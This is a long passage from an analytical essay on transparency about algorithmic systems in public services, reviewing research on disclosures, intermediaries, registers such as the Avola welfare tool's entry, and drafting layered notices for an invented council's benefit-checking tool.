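The GDPR, the European data protection law, treats transparency mainly as giving individuals information and explanations so that they can make their own decisions. Felzmann and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because people also consider who is giving them the information. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that informing people can also reassure them that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. A company that volunteers details about its product signals that it is willing to answer for what it does. Felzmann and colleagues call this view of transparency relational.

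A company can fake such a signal. Felzmann and colleagues therefore advise people to look at how an organisation has behaved over time. They also insist that people need outside bodies to hold an organisation to account, because users have much less power than it does.

This helps explain why people might believe a leaflet from one organisation and dismiss the same leaflet from another, which the seven proposals do not. An organisation with a bad record may have to correct its past failings before anyone will listen to its explanations. But Felzmann and colleagues focus mainly on communication between technology providers and their users, so they say little about voters who never use a system.

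Bates and colleagues are also warier of treating trust as a goal, especially for people who have experienced discrimination from institutions. An accurate account of a bad system ought to reduce trust in it. Felzmann and colleagues would probably agree, because they think responsible trust depends on evidence that an organisation deserves it.

### A label for the person using the tool

Mona Sloane and colleagues propose designing disclosures for a particular profession. *Introducing contextual transparency for automated decision systems* (2023) proposes a label, modelled on the nutrition labels on food, for software that ranks job candidates. Its main example is LinkedIn Recruiter, where recruiters enter keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT and receive a ranked list of people. According to NYU Tandon's *Better transparency*, the researchers found that recruiters checked the results and often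 adjusted their keywords, but said that not knowing how the ranking worked made it harder to recruit for diversity.

Part of the label would describe how the system works in general, and part would change with each search. Recruiters could then judge whether the results matched what they meant to ask for, and refine the search. To design such a label, Sloane and colleagues would interview or survey the professionals, study the software's inputs and outputs, and link the information to a desired outcome, such as a more varied pool of candidates. They would evaluate the label through interviews and work diaries and, if possible, by comparing recruiters who see it with those who don't. Bates and colleagues offer nothing this specific. An organisation that wants to help its own caseworkers could follow Sloane and colleagues' method with few changes.

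Job applicants would get much less out of the label. Simpson and colleagues describe hiring as a series of decisions by people and software, from the advertisement to the background check. Even with a perfect label on one tool, a rejected applicant would not know which step had ruled them out. Citizens who wonder whether employers should use software to rank people at all would need information that there is no reason to include in a label for recruiters, such as how many employers do so and who gets fewer interviews as a result.

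Simpson and colleagues have since extended the approach to a whole market. They worked with recruiters to build the TARAI Index, a public database of what recruiting tools do, what their makers claim and assume, and how clearly the makers explain the AI. The researchers note that these makers, unlike makers of medical products, do not have to provide evidence for their claims. Buyers can use the index to compare claims, but someone still has to test them. The index also shows that outsiders can reduce information asymmetry a little without waiting for a law.

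### Professional readers and open oversight

Even good labels take time to read, and most people deal with far more data systems than they could study. Jonathan Obar's solution, as Bates and colleagues describe it, is for professional intermediaries, similar to lawyers, accountants or trustees, to interpret disclosures for people and protect their personal information. This is a sensible division of labour, since people already rely on professionals to audit their banks. Intermediaries would also give people a means of acting on information, without which Obar thinks access is of little value.

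People who struggle to pay their rent are unlikely to hire one of these professionals. The professionals would also work for their clients, so an adviser could do a good job by getting one client's data deleted, even if the organisation went on treating everyone else as before. Bates and colleagues consider Obar's approach less social than their own for similar reasons. But an intermediary that acted for a large group, as a trade union does, could serve both individual and collective interests.

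The legal scholar Margot Kaminski is more concerned with the people who oversee organisations. Many transparency schemes leave part of this oversight to the private sector, which Kaminski calls collaborative governance. The overseers may then come to serve the companies they are supposed to oversee, a problem known as regulatory capture. In *Understanding Transparency in Algorithmic Accountability* (2020), Kaminski therefore argues for outside input and for "second-order transparency", or openness about the oversight regime itself.

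If the DWP set up a panel to help decide what to disclose about its identity checks, second-order transparency would mean publishing who sat on the panel, who paid them, what they asked for, and what the department refused to disclose. Without this, a department could ignore its panel and still advertise that it had one. Bates and colleagues include Kaminski's idea in their own proposal for joint decisions, so the two approaches can work together.

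### A three-part test

Murray-Rust and colleagues, who do not cite Bates and colleagues' 2023 paper, suggest three questions to ask of any planned disclosure about AI in public services:

1. Can the organisation produce it?
2. Does it relate to people's lived experience?
3. Can people act on it?

A disclosure is meaningful only if the answer to all three questions is yes. An organisation may be unable to produce something because the science does not exist, because privacy law or a supplier's contract forbids it, or because its staff lack the skills. People can act on a disclosure if they can correct the data, appeal, go elsewhere, damage the organisation's reputation, or help to redesign the service.

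What organisations should disclose depends on the audience. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of a freedom of information request, which is obscure to many individuals but useful to an organised group that knows what it is looking for. Similarly, someone who has just failed One Login's face check can do nothing with its false reject rate, but a disability charity might use the figure to demand better testing.

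The test also shows what organisations could easily add. If One Login gave users the reason for a failed face check, which staff can already see, someone in poor lighting could move to a window and try again. Giving the reason would pass all three parts of the test, unless it helped impostors too much.

This test is the closest of the rivals to socially meaningful transparency. Murray-Rust and colleagues include collective action, and want disclosures to help people realise that they belong to a group suffering discrimination. The test is easier to apply to a draft than seven general proposals. But an organisation could apply it to every disclosure it makes and never mention its most important system, so the test works best once outsiders know which systems exist.

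### Does transparency leave the trade in data intact?

Matthew Crain, who studied data brokers, argues that companies have power over people because they can treat personal information as a commodity. Telling people about the trade does not change this. According to Bates and colleagues, Crain is among those who would put less effort into transparency and more into ending the buying and selling of personal information.

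In September 2013, for example, the data broker Acxiom opened a website where Americans could look up their marketing profiles, correct them and opt out. Culture Digitally's *Reveal a little to hide a lot* (2013) describes this as a public relations move to fend off regulation. The site showed people mostly basic facts, and much less of what the company had inferred about their lifestyles. Opting out took a long series of clicks and several forms, and the opt-out from online tracking stopped working if users cleared their browser cookies. People who corrected their profiles were also improving Acxiom's product for free.

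Disclosure may even have delayed stronger rules. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that 85% of major websites collected information about consumers while only 14% disclosed it. Data brokers and marketers responded by campaigning for companies to post privacy policies, and the agency agreed to give the industry more time to regulate itself. Culture Digitally infers Acxiom's motive mainly from the fact that its website appeared while Congress and regulators were investigating data brokers. The inference is plausible, but it does not show that Congress would have passed a law if Acxiom had disclosed nothing.

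Bates and colleagues agree with much of this criticism of existing practice, but do not accept that transparency must always be so limited. Acxiom's website would not have met most of their seven proposals, since the company alone chose what to show and opened the site long after it had built its business. Even a website that met all seven would have left the trade in place, so Crain is right that disclosure cannot end it by itself. But his remedy also needs disclosure, because voters are unlikely to demand an end to a trade they know nothing about. Disclosure is most dangerous when a company offers it as a reason not to be regulated, and legislators should be suspicious of that bargain.

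The objection applies less directly to a benefits department that does not sell its records. But public bodies do give companies access to data, as the NHS did with its COVID-19 Data Store, and a public account should include what the companies get in return.

### When the real question is a ban

Brevini and Pasquale worry that calls for transparency can legitimise a system. Their worry applies even to an honest organisation with nothing to sell. Suppose a justice ministry publishes a clear leaflet about an algorithm that helps judges sentence offenders. Readers will ask how accurate it is and whether a judge can overrule it. These are good questions, but they assume that judges should use such an algorithm at all.

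Disclosing early is the best reply to this. If the ministry publishes its plans before it buys anything, people can still reject them. It should explain in those plans why it wants the system, what alternatives it considered, and who can stop the project. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe a strong form of public participation in which marginalised communities can contest or even dismantle AI systems. An organisation that has already ruled out dropping a project should say so. Campaigners could then reasonably refuse to join its consultation, because their presence would make it more credible.

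Early disclosure does not help with systems already running. But campaigners can demand an account of a system while also demanding its abolition, and the account may strengthen their case. A plain description of the trafficking model Veale came across, which mainly predicted the location of car washes, would have been a powerful argument for scrapping it. So the worry is a good reason to demand more than disclosure, but a weaker reason to refuse it.

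### Who speaks for "diverse publics"?

Bates and colleagues accept that there is no single public. But they don't say how to choose representatives of different groups, or what to do when those representatives disagree. A taxpayer worried about fraud and a claimant who has failed an identity check, for example, may want to know very different things.

Murray-Rust and colleagues describe several ways participation can go wrong. Citizens often have no real power over the decision, and the people who get heard tend to belong to groups that already have influence. Meetings that aim for consensus can also smooth over serious disagreements. For an identity check, the way participants are recruited could easily exclude the most important people. An online consultation open only to users who had signed in would miss everyone who had failed to sign in.

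Working with community organisations would help, although they have their own priorities and funders and may not speak for everyone they serve. Asking people about concrete situations would also help. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite workshops in Finland that asked residents what would make a public AI service trustworthy, using plain language and scenarios such as an algorithm deciding who gets a subsidy. Their answers shaped design guidelines, which highlighted choices about consent and review by a human. The residents evidently wanted some control as well as information.

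Murray-Rust and colleagues also suggest designing for disagreement. They draw on agonistic pluralism, a school of political thought that treats conflict between legitimate opponents as a normal and productive part of democracy. Under this approach, a panel that disagreed could publish its majority and minority opinions, and the organisation would have to respond to both. Affected people would also need a way to challenge decisions directly, so that they did not depend entirely on the panel's members.

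None of this makes a panel fully representative. But without a panel, the organisation decides for itself what the public wants to know, and it is even less representative. An imperfect panel is therefore an improvement, as long as the organisation does not present the panel's approval as the public's consent.

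## Who can use a disclosure, and what does each audience need?

A panel can help an organisation decide what to publish, but somebody still has to read the result and object if something is wrong. Bates and colleagues recall that supporters of open government in Britain once expected an army of "armchair auditors" to go through official data and hold public bodies to account. In *Transparent to whom*, Kemper and Kolkman argue that nobody can take such an audience for granted, and that disclosure leads to accountability only where some readers are able and willing to criticise what they read.

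### The critical audience

Kemper and Kolkman draw on two and a half years of fieldwork on models in government and the analytics industry. One of their examples is the 2050 Calculator, a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers made it open source so that anyone could examine the details, then noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people challenged the model's results less because it was open. These are only the developers' impressions, but an obvious explanation is that each reader assumes somebody else has checked.

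Few people have the skills to review a complex model, and those who do may share its makers' assumptions. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model of future pensions. The office used the same type of model itself, which made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to ask whether that type of model suited the job. Kemper and Kolkman infer this reluctance from the shared method and do not show that the review missed anything. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, also reviewed Pensim2. Expertise was limited even inside the organisation, where one of Pensim2's developers did not know where some of its parameters came from.

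Kemper and Kolkman borrow the idea of a critical audience from Michael Betancourt, who writes about glitches, the noticeable faults in digital images and sound. Betancourt argues that a glitch makes people think about technology only if they consider the glitch meaningful, and that most people just blame their device. Someone who fails an online face check may blame their phone and never wonder whether the software works badly for people like them.

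Disclosure may do some good even if nobody reads it, because officials who have to describe a system may check it first. That makes an organisation more careful but not more accountable. How much expertise readers need depends on what they are trying to decide. The examples in *Transparent to whom* are specialist models, which makes criticism look harder than it often is. A claimant can notice that a decision letter gives the wrong income without understanding statistics.

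### Five audiences and their decisions

| Audience | Decisions they can take | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people | Correct their data, appeal, use another route, ask for help | That a system played a part, which data it used about them, how to challenge the result |
| The wider public | Support or oppose a use of data, vote, campaign | What the system is for, who controls the data, who profits, who could lose out |
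| Intermediaries | Investigate, publish, advise, mediate, help to bring a case | Error rates, full risk assessments, contracts, a contact who will answer questions |
| Elected representatives | Approve, fund, restrict or stop a system | The reasons for using it, the alternatives, the values it trades off, the results of checks |
| Regulators and courts | Order changes, impose penalties, overturn decisions | Evidence about the system and the individual case, including material too sensitive to publish |

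People can belong to more than one of these groups. A claimant who also votes may want to know both how to appeal a decision and whether the city should keep using the software next year.

Elected representatives need information of their own, but they are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the organisation. A case in Rotterdam shows why they need it. In 2021 the city's Court of Auditors, an independent body that examines the municipality's work for the council, reported on a tool for detecting improper benefit claims. According to *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, on the trade website Gemeente.nu, the tool contained variables that unintentionally selected people by ethnicity. Its developers had also trained it only on claimants whom the city had already reinvestigated. The city stopped using it. MPs in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament,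 asked ministers for their reaction, and the government answered that Rotterdam was primarily responsible for responding.

The auditors returned in May 2024 with a follow-up report, *Kleur bekennen*. They found improvements, but mainly criticised the city for letting officials, rather than elected politicians, decide which risks were acceptable. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rotterdams politiek-bestuurlijk waardenkader algoritmes 2025* (2025) describes how the city then drafted a list of values to guide its use of algorithms and presented it to a group of councillors. The councillors asked dozens of questions and proposed additions such as human dignity and supervision. One question was why the city should work with algorithms at all, and the answer was effectiveness and efficiency. A comparison with the alternatives might have helped with that question, but a table of error rates would not have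 helped much.

Councillors may also lack the ability that Kemper and Kolkman's argument requires. Surveys show that Dutch council members doubt whether they know enough about AI, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The report adds that only a few local audit bodies examine AI systems, as Rotterdam's did, and only sporadically.

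### What people say about uses of their data

Bates and colleagues note that many respondents to surveys of the British public want to know who can see their personal data and where organisations keep it. According to the Office for National Statistics, Living With Data's 2020 review of existing research found that people cared more about who controlled their data than about the type of data, its uses or who benefited.

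Living With Data then asked the public about its six systems in a survey, focus groups and interviews. Only 5% of people supported companies profiting from personal data, according to the University of Sheffield's *Majority of public don't want use of their personal data to result in harm or corporate profit*. Only one in ten had no concerns about companies helping provide public services such as health or welfare. People were particularly worried about the role of large technology companies, such as Amazon and Palantir, in the NHS COVID-19 Data Store.

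These answers suggest that a public account of the Data Store should list the companies near the top, along with what they can see and what they gain. The Living With Data team had the most trouble finding this information.

An organisation should not expect such an account to reassure people. The researchers found that those who knew most about data uses were the most concerned about them, and concluded that clarity about companies' involvement may reduce confusion but won't reduce concern. Knowledge may not be what causes the concern, since worried people may also read more about data uses. But the finding gives little support to the common hope that critics will calm down once they understand the system.

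Some distrust has little to do with the data system itself. The University of Sheffield's *New survey finds high level of public concern* reports that it can come from people's attitudes to an organisation or a whole sector. A better description of one database will not change those attitudes. Helen Kennedy, who led the project, wants organisations to consult the public case by case about how data uses should change, especially the people those uses harm.

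### Thirty-two people design a disclosure

Opinion surveys are a poor way to find out what people would want from a disclosure about a subject they have never thought about. In *Engaging with the public about algorithmic transparency in the public sector* (2021), the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation says it chose a deliberative study because public awareness of algorithms in public services was low. In a deliberative study, people learn about a subject and discuss it before giving their views.

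The research company BritainThinks ran the study online in April and May 2021 and reported it in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021). It recruited 36 people from across the UK, of whom 32 finished. It chose people with different levels of digital skill and trust in institutions, aiming for variety rather than a representative sample. Twelve had recent experience of something similar to the examples discussed: a car park that reads number plates, a video job interview, or contact with the police or courts. Participants answered questions on a website and met in groups of six for 90-minute video discussions. In the last of three phases, they designed disclosures themselves. BritainThinks paid them, and CDEI staff watched the discussions.

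At the start, hardly any participants knew that public bodies used algorithms, though a few remembered the one that helped to set A-level grades in 2020. Some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example of computer-assisted decision-making. After learning more, participants wanted everything to be available somewhere, unless publishing it carried risks, such as helping criminals. But they expected to look at it only if something went wrong for them.

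Halfway through, BritainThinks asked the participants which kind of access mattered most:

| Most important | Participants (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Simple information for citizens about decisions that affect them directly | 12 |
| Detailed technical information for citizens about those decisions | 10 |
| Simple information for citizens about algorithms in general | 5 |
| Detailed information for experts, journalists and charities | 3 |
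| Detailed technical information for citizens about algorithms in general | 2 |

Of the 32 participants, 22 put affected people first and only three chose experts. But when participants had to design real disclosures, some realised that they would never read the details themselves and came to think that experts' access mattered more. People's answers therefore depend partly on whether they are thinking about their rights or about what they would make time to read. Both answers are reasonable, but an organisation that asked only who should come first would probably write a lot of text that few people read.

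The participants settled on two tiers of information. People would get the first tier before or when they encountered the algorithm. It would cover what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it, and how to ask a question, including offline. Everything else would be on a website for anyone who wanted it. For a car park, participants thought the website might be enough. They gave the recruitment algorithm an average trust score of 3.9 out of 10, and wanted applicants to learn about it before deciding whether to apply. Some expected leaflets through the door about the police system, which used past crime data to decide where to send officers.

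Better information did not make everyone more trusting. One man, whom BritainThinks calls Randeep, lowered his trust score for the recruitment algorithm from 2 out of 10 to 1. He also said he was now very likely to look up information about an algorithm if he knew an organisation was using one. His response is a failure if the goal is to raise trust, but an organisation that wants critical readers should welcome it.

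The participants ranked commercial information ninth out of ten categories, just above technical details. This seems inconsistent with Living With Data's findings about companies and profit. The difference may come from the examples, since BritainThinks described a police force, a car park and an employer using software, while Living With Data's Data Store involved well-known companies and health records. An organisation should probably ask people about the system it will describe rather than rely on a general ranking.

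As BritainThinks warns, 32 participants are too few for reliable percentages. The discussions are better evidence of the reasons people give and how they change their minds.

### From two tiers to a government standard

The study informed the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), the template for British government records such as the one for GOV.UK One Login. The ATRS also has two tiers. The first is a short, non-technical description of the tool and the reasons for using it, and the second gives much more detail about the data, the technology and the risks.

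Officials consulted experts before the public. The Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) explains that officials first grouped the information experts had asked for, then checked whether public bodies were already collecting it. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Strengthening Algorithmic Transparency in the United Kingdom*, they then ran the public deliberation to help them weigh depth against accessibility. BritainThinks' participants therefore mostly sorted categories others had chosen, although they did add data privacy as a category of its own. This was a real contribution, but a more modest one than the joint decisions Bates and colleagues have in mind.

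The ATRS adopted the two tiers that participants proposed, but not their idea that the short tier should reach people when they encounter an algorithm. Both tiers are in the same online record, so people see the short description only if they look for it, which someone who has just failed a face check is unlikely to do. A public body could easily fix this by putting two or three sentences, a link and a telephone number on the screen or in the decision letter.

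### Mapping a welfare tool from its public record

The detailed tier is for people with the time and skill to study it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied how much such readers can learn from a public record. They examined one entry in a Dutch city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms the city uses. They call the city De Gemeente ("the municipality") to protect its identity. The entry covers Avola, a decision-support tool that applies the legal rules on welfare benefits to an applicant's data. Avola does not learn from past cases, and a caseworker makes the final decision.

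Eight people took part in the study. Four worked for the municipality, three of them on algorithm governance and one as Avola's product owner. Two were researchers for a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The other two worked for campaign groups, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. The municipal staff gave interviews, and the outsiders attended a first workshop. Six of the eight, two from each kind of organisation, then took part in mapping workshops, with separate sessions for municipal staff and outsiders.

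At these three-hour workshops, participants received a large paper map of Avola and everything around it. The researchers had drawn the map mainly from the register entry, with some parts from other documents. Participants worked alone for 40 minutes, correcting the map and answering 11 questions, then spent another 40 minutes comparing notes. The researchers merged the six maps into one.

They then analysed the merged map with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as wrongly denying someone benefits. They map who controls each part of the system and what feedback those people receive. Then they look for actions, or failures to act, that could cause a loss, and work out how they might happen. The method suits Avola because a caseworker, a complaints office or a politician could fail to correct a mistake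 even if the software worked as intended.

The register entry covered a lot of ground but gave little detail on each point:

| Subject | What readers could learn | What was missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The datasets it uses and the laws it applies | What type of algorithm it is and how it works in practice |
| Caseworkers | They have the final say | The conditions in which they decide, such as time pressure |
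| Risk assessments | The city had carried out two, on data protection and fundamental rights | Who took part, when, for which version of Avola, and what they found |
| Complaints | The municipality has a complaints procedure | How staff handle complaints, and other routes such as the ombudsman or the courts |
| Freedom of information | People can request documents | Which department deals with requests |

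Each group noticed different gaps. The campaigners asked about the technology, the assessments and the supplier's accountability. The municipal staff added the politicians who had commissioned Avola and who approve or reject such systems before use. The ombudsman's researchers added the least, mainly counsellors and organisations that support young people. One researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". The researchers wanted to understand how the system affected residents more than how it worked, and one pointed out that the meeting between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

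Intermediaries evidently have different needs. A campaigner could use a full risk assessment, while an ombudsman may find the file on one person's case more useful.

### Hazards that the register entry did not reveal

One scenario began with an ombudsman researcher's concern that the official records Avola checks could be out of date. A caseworker who believes the software simply applies the law might accept a wrong result, and an eligible person would lose their benefits. A campaigner added that caseworkers might be short of time or have to justify to quality-control staff any decision that differed from Avola's. The register's statement that a human has the final say is therefore true, but it doesn't ensure that the human will correct Avola's mistakes.

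In another scenario, the person complains, and the municipality passes the complaint to their caseworker, who may well fix the error. But if nobody compares complaints, the municipality will not notice that the same error is affecting other people, and the supplier will not correct it.

The remaining scenarios concern outsiders who try to help. The municipality let de Troya and colleagues read the assessment of fundamental rights, which the public would have to request. They found no evidence of rights violations. However, the assessment mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them, and dismissed its errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". An ombudsman could not use this to check how Avola applied the law, and a campaign group would struggle to build a court case on it. Readers of the register entry saw only a "yes" confirming that the assessment existed.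 A link to the whole document would have let them see this weakness.

These scenarios came only partly from the workshops. The weak evidence on errors came from the assessment itself, and earlier research had already shown that people can rely too heavily on software. Participants contributed mainly by connecting such problems to Avola and asking questions that led the researchers to the right documents. The scenarios describe things that could go wrong, and the study does not show that any has happened to an applicant.

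Six maps of one tool in one city are enough to show that informed readers can still have basic questions after reading a register entry, but not how common this is. Only two people took part from each kind of organisation, so any difference between ombudsman staff and campaigners may simply reflect the four individuals. Open State, one of the campaigners' employers, had already published a summary of its five-star model for transparent algorithms, in which it urged the Dutch government to make algorithmic transparency a priority (Open State, 2024), so its staff were likely to be demanding readers. The study is good evidence about what some intermediaries need, but no welfare applicants, caseworkers or software developers took part, so it doesn't show what an applicant would make of the entry.

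### Write for citizens or for those who act for them?

De Troya and colleagues report that Rotterdam's auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. The website of the Dutch national register, the Algoritmeregister, lists citizens, their advocates, the media and supervisors as its audiences. In May and June 2023, the team behind the national register studied what different groups of users expected from it, and planned to repeat the study once the register was fuller.

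Some critics think registers should stop trying to serve everyone. De Troya and colleagues note that the Rotterdam auditors and the researcher Esther Nieuwenhuizen have proposed a shift from informing citizens to informing oversight bodies and watchdogs. De Troya and colleagues themselves want experts such as ombudsmen, campaigners and journalists to have more say in what registers contain. These experts know what to look for, can compare many systems, and may have powers that individuals lack. Dutch municipalities, for example, must cooperate with an ombudsman's investigation, though a campaign group can only persuade. Unlike the paid professionals in Obar's proposal, these intermediaries already exist and generally work for the public.

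The campaign group Bits of Freedom (2025) examined how Dutch municipalities use algorithms and found that they often had no legal basis for doing so. Their impact assessments were sometimes missing or too limited, and the municipalities were badly prepared to share documents. A claimant could hardly have discovered any of this from a decision letter. Many people also seem to expect this kind of scrutiny on their behalf. In a 2020 survey quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Who cares what the public think?* (2022), 54% of respondents named the government, and 48% independent regulators, as having the most responsibility for directing technology's effects on society.

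In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) make the opposite case, that users should be able to decide rationally and independently whether to trust an AI system. They want users to get honest information that they can understand and relate to what they see when they use the system. They accept that different groups need different explanations and that too much detail can overwhelm people. But an organisation that writes only for experts has no reason to solve these problems, and affected people would depend on someone else to notice what had happened to them.

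Addressing affected people directly also has practical advantages. An applicant can tell whether the city has recorded their income correctly, which a journalist can't learn from an error rate. Applicants may have only a few weeks to appeal, while an investigation can take months. Intermediaries learn about many problems from the people affected, who must first realise that something is wrong.

The two positions conflict only if an organisation publishes a single text. A register entry written for everyone tends to be too technical for applicants and not detailed enough for campaigners, which is roughly what happened with Avola. It would be better to tell applicants in their decision letters that software helped to assess their claim, which data it used and how to challenge the result. The organisation could also publish the full assessments and error figures for intermediaries. Councillors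 and the wider public need a third account, which explains the system's purpose and the alternatives to it. Intermediaries can help with this. Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), for example, is a plain-language summary of the local auditors' findings on the city's algorithms, and it begins by explaining what an algorithm is. The auditors welcomed the city's public list but found it too general.

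In its 2025 response to the audit, Gemeente Rotterdam promises to make its register easier to read by writing entries at an intermediate language level where possible. It also says that transparency is firmly established in its procedures and needs no extra attention for now. This is surprising, because a year earlier the director of the audit office had told the council that the city was not very open with residents about its algorithms and had not yet kept its promise to involve them in developing new ones. Plainer entries will help residents who visit the register, but the city still has to decide what it wants them to be able to do there.

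### People with no intermediary

Disclosures written for intermediaries do little for people who never reach one. A welfare applicant may reach an ombudsman only after noticing a mistake, complaining to the municipality and receiving an unsatisfactory answer. Some people give up long before then, and others never suspect a mistake.

Official complaint figures are a poor guide to how many such people there are. Only a few Dutch regulators receive complaints from citizens about algorithms, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands winter 2023 2024* (2024). The authority suggests this may be because organisations disclose too little about their algorithms and have no duty to report incidents. If so, poor disclosure also keeps its consequences out of the complaint figures, because people can't complain about a system they don't know exists.

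When Rotterdam's councillors asked how citizens could contribute to the development of algorithms, officials said that people could call the city's general telephone number and be passed on to an algorithm expert, or make a freedom of information request. The telephone number is useful for people without internet access, provided that whoever answers knows what to do with the call. A freedom of information request is much less useful. The campaigners in the Avola study thought it would deter most citizens and mainly serve experts like themselves.

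For people on their own, the most important disclosures are the decision letter and the caseworker's explanation. The letter should list the main facts behind the decision, so that the reader can spot an outdated address or income without understanding the software. The caseworker should be able to explain how those facts led to the result. The city could also send information to the counsellors and youth organisations that the ombudsman's researchers added to the map, since people may already trust them.

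An organisation can also look for mistakes that nobody has reported. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of systems that profile and select people. A city using a tool like Avola could have an experienced caseworker reassess a random sample of refusals without seeing the software's answer. This would catch some errors affecting people who never complained and give the city an error rate to publish.

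## How should an account of a data system be written and shown?

A decision letter has room for about ten sentences, so the writer has to choose them carefully. The following example shows what can go wrong; the council, its figures and its notices are all invented. The council uses an algorithmic tool to look for errors in benefit claims. The tool screens 20,000 claims a year, of which 400 contain an error. It flags 1,000 claims, and the council pays nothing on a flagged claim until an officer has checked it.

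| | Claim contains an error | Claim is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 18,900 | 19,000 |
| Total | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |

The council could truthfully advertise the tool as 96% accurate, because it classifies 19,200 of 20,000 claims properly, 300 of them faulty and 18,900 correct. But 7 in 10 flagged claimants wait for their money without cause, and the tool still misses 100 errors. The percentage is high mainly because errors are rare. A tool that never flagged anything would catch no errors but would still be 98% accurate, because 19,600 of the claims are correct.

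The council's tool has some value. If officers checked 1,000 claims at random, they would find about 20 errors instead of the 300 they find with the tool. Councillors and residents may disagree about whether 300 corrected claims justify 700 needless delays, but they need both numbers to discuss it.

A single headline figure is risky because people turn it into a rule of thumb. In an online experiment on the cost of credit, the FCA found that participants understood annual percentage rates poorly, yet many assumed that a low rate meant a low total cost. Someone who reads "96% accurate" could easily conclude that a flagged claim is 96% likely to contain an error, when the real figure is 30%.

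### A true but evasive notice

The council's first draft might look like this:

> We use advanced technology to process claims efficiently. Our system is 96% accurate, and our officers make all final decisions. To protect public money, we may carry out further checks on your claim. You can read about how we use your information in our privacy policy.

Mei and colleagues define honest information as true, as comprehensive as necessary, and free of any intent to deceive. This notice contains nothing false, but it fails at least the second condition because claimants can't tell from it whether the tool has flagged them, which data it used, how long they will wait or how to correct a mistake.

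To improve it, the writer has to decide what the tool is for. "To protect public money" suggests fraud, but many errors may be honest mistakes, and some may leave claimants with too little. The writer also has to find out whose data the council uses. A claim may depend on the income of a partner or adult child who never filled in the form. If a supplier receives this data, the council should name the supplier and explain what it may do with the data.

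The statement about officers needs particular care. An officer decides whether each claim is correct, but the tool's output determines who has to wait, and the wait itself harms someone with rent due.

The council should also admit what it has not found out, such as whether the tool flags self-employed people more often than others. It also has to explain how people can object. Schor, Norval and colleagues (*Mind The Gap*, 2024) asked designers how a lender should explain its credit scoring to applicants. One replied that "what's missing here is what to do, the next steps", and thought that information without them could simply frustrate people. Murray-Rust and colleagues suggest letting people respond directly to an explanation. If a system bases a refusal on two facts and one is wrong, the applicant could say so and trigger a new assessment.

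A checklist can help the writer notice omissions. In *Applying Transparency in Artificial Intelligence based Personalization Systems*, Schelenz, Segal and Gal (2020) list 23 questions for designers of services such as Netflix and Spotify, covering the data going in, the processing, what users see and how much control they have. They advise designers to answer honestly and set priorities rather than chase a high score. They also warn that people who believe they are in control may share more data, even if their control isn't real. The council should therefore not invite claimants to send in evidence that no officer will read.

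### One account in three layers

A layered notice gives everyone the most important information first and lets them read further if they want. This suits people who read on a phone or have little time. The OECD's *Enhancing online disclosure effectiveness* names small screens and information overload among the obstacles to online disclosures, and adds that businesses sometimes focus on technical compliance instead of helping consumers decide. Even Meta, which has an interest in how regulators judge its notices, accepts in a white paper that privacy policies cannot be a company's only way of telling people about their data.

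For the invented council, the first layer is a letter to each flagged claimant:

> Your claim needs an extra check, so we cannot pay you yet. A computer program found that the weekly income on your form, £212, differs from the £260 in your employer's tax records. This does not mean we suspect you of fraud. About seven in ten of the claims we check turn out to be correct. An officer will decide your claim by 14 March. If £260 is wrong, you can call us or bring a payslip to the council office. If you cannot pay your rent while you wait, you can ask us for an emergency payment. If you disagree with our decision, you can appeal within one month.

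The second layer is a public page for residents, journalists and councillors:

> We use a computer program to find errors in benefit claims before we pay them. Last year it screened 20,000 claims and flagged 1,000. Officers found errors in 300 of these. The other 700 were correct, and we paid them nine working days late on average. We estimate that the program missed about 100 errors. The company that supplies it can see the names, addresses and incomes of claimants and the people who live with them. We do not yet know whether the program flags some groups more often than others. Councillors will decide in October whether to keep it, and you can send them your views until then.

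The third layer is a detailed record for specialists:

> The program found about 75% of all errors and flagged 3.6% of correct claims. To estimate how many errors it missed, we rechecked 1,000 unflagged claims chosen at random and found five errors. We trained the program on claims that officers had already chosen to investigate, so it may work less well on others. We attach the supplier's contract, our impact assessment and the test results.

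The £260 appears only in the letter because it is personal. The estimate of missed errors is on the public page and in the record but not in the letter, since a flagged claimant can do nothing with it. The 96% accuracy figure could also go in the record, next to the 98% that a tool flagging nothing would score.

Layers can let an organisation put awkward facts where few people look, as GOV.UK One Login did with its storage of facial images. The first layer should include anything that would unpleasantly surprise its readers if they found it in the third. The council could check this by asking someone to read the letter, then the record, and say what they think they should have been told sooner.

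### Telling people in time

The letter arrives after the tool has flagged the claim, so the council should also put two sentences on the application form explaining that a program will compare the income a claimant enters with tax records. Claimants can then check their figures before they send them. One of the designers Schor and colleagues interviewed saw no point in telling people about a use of their data after they had given access to it. Another thought that people who make videos would rather learn a website's rules before making a video than read a good explanation of why it was removed.

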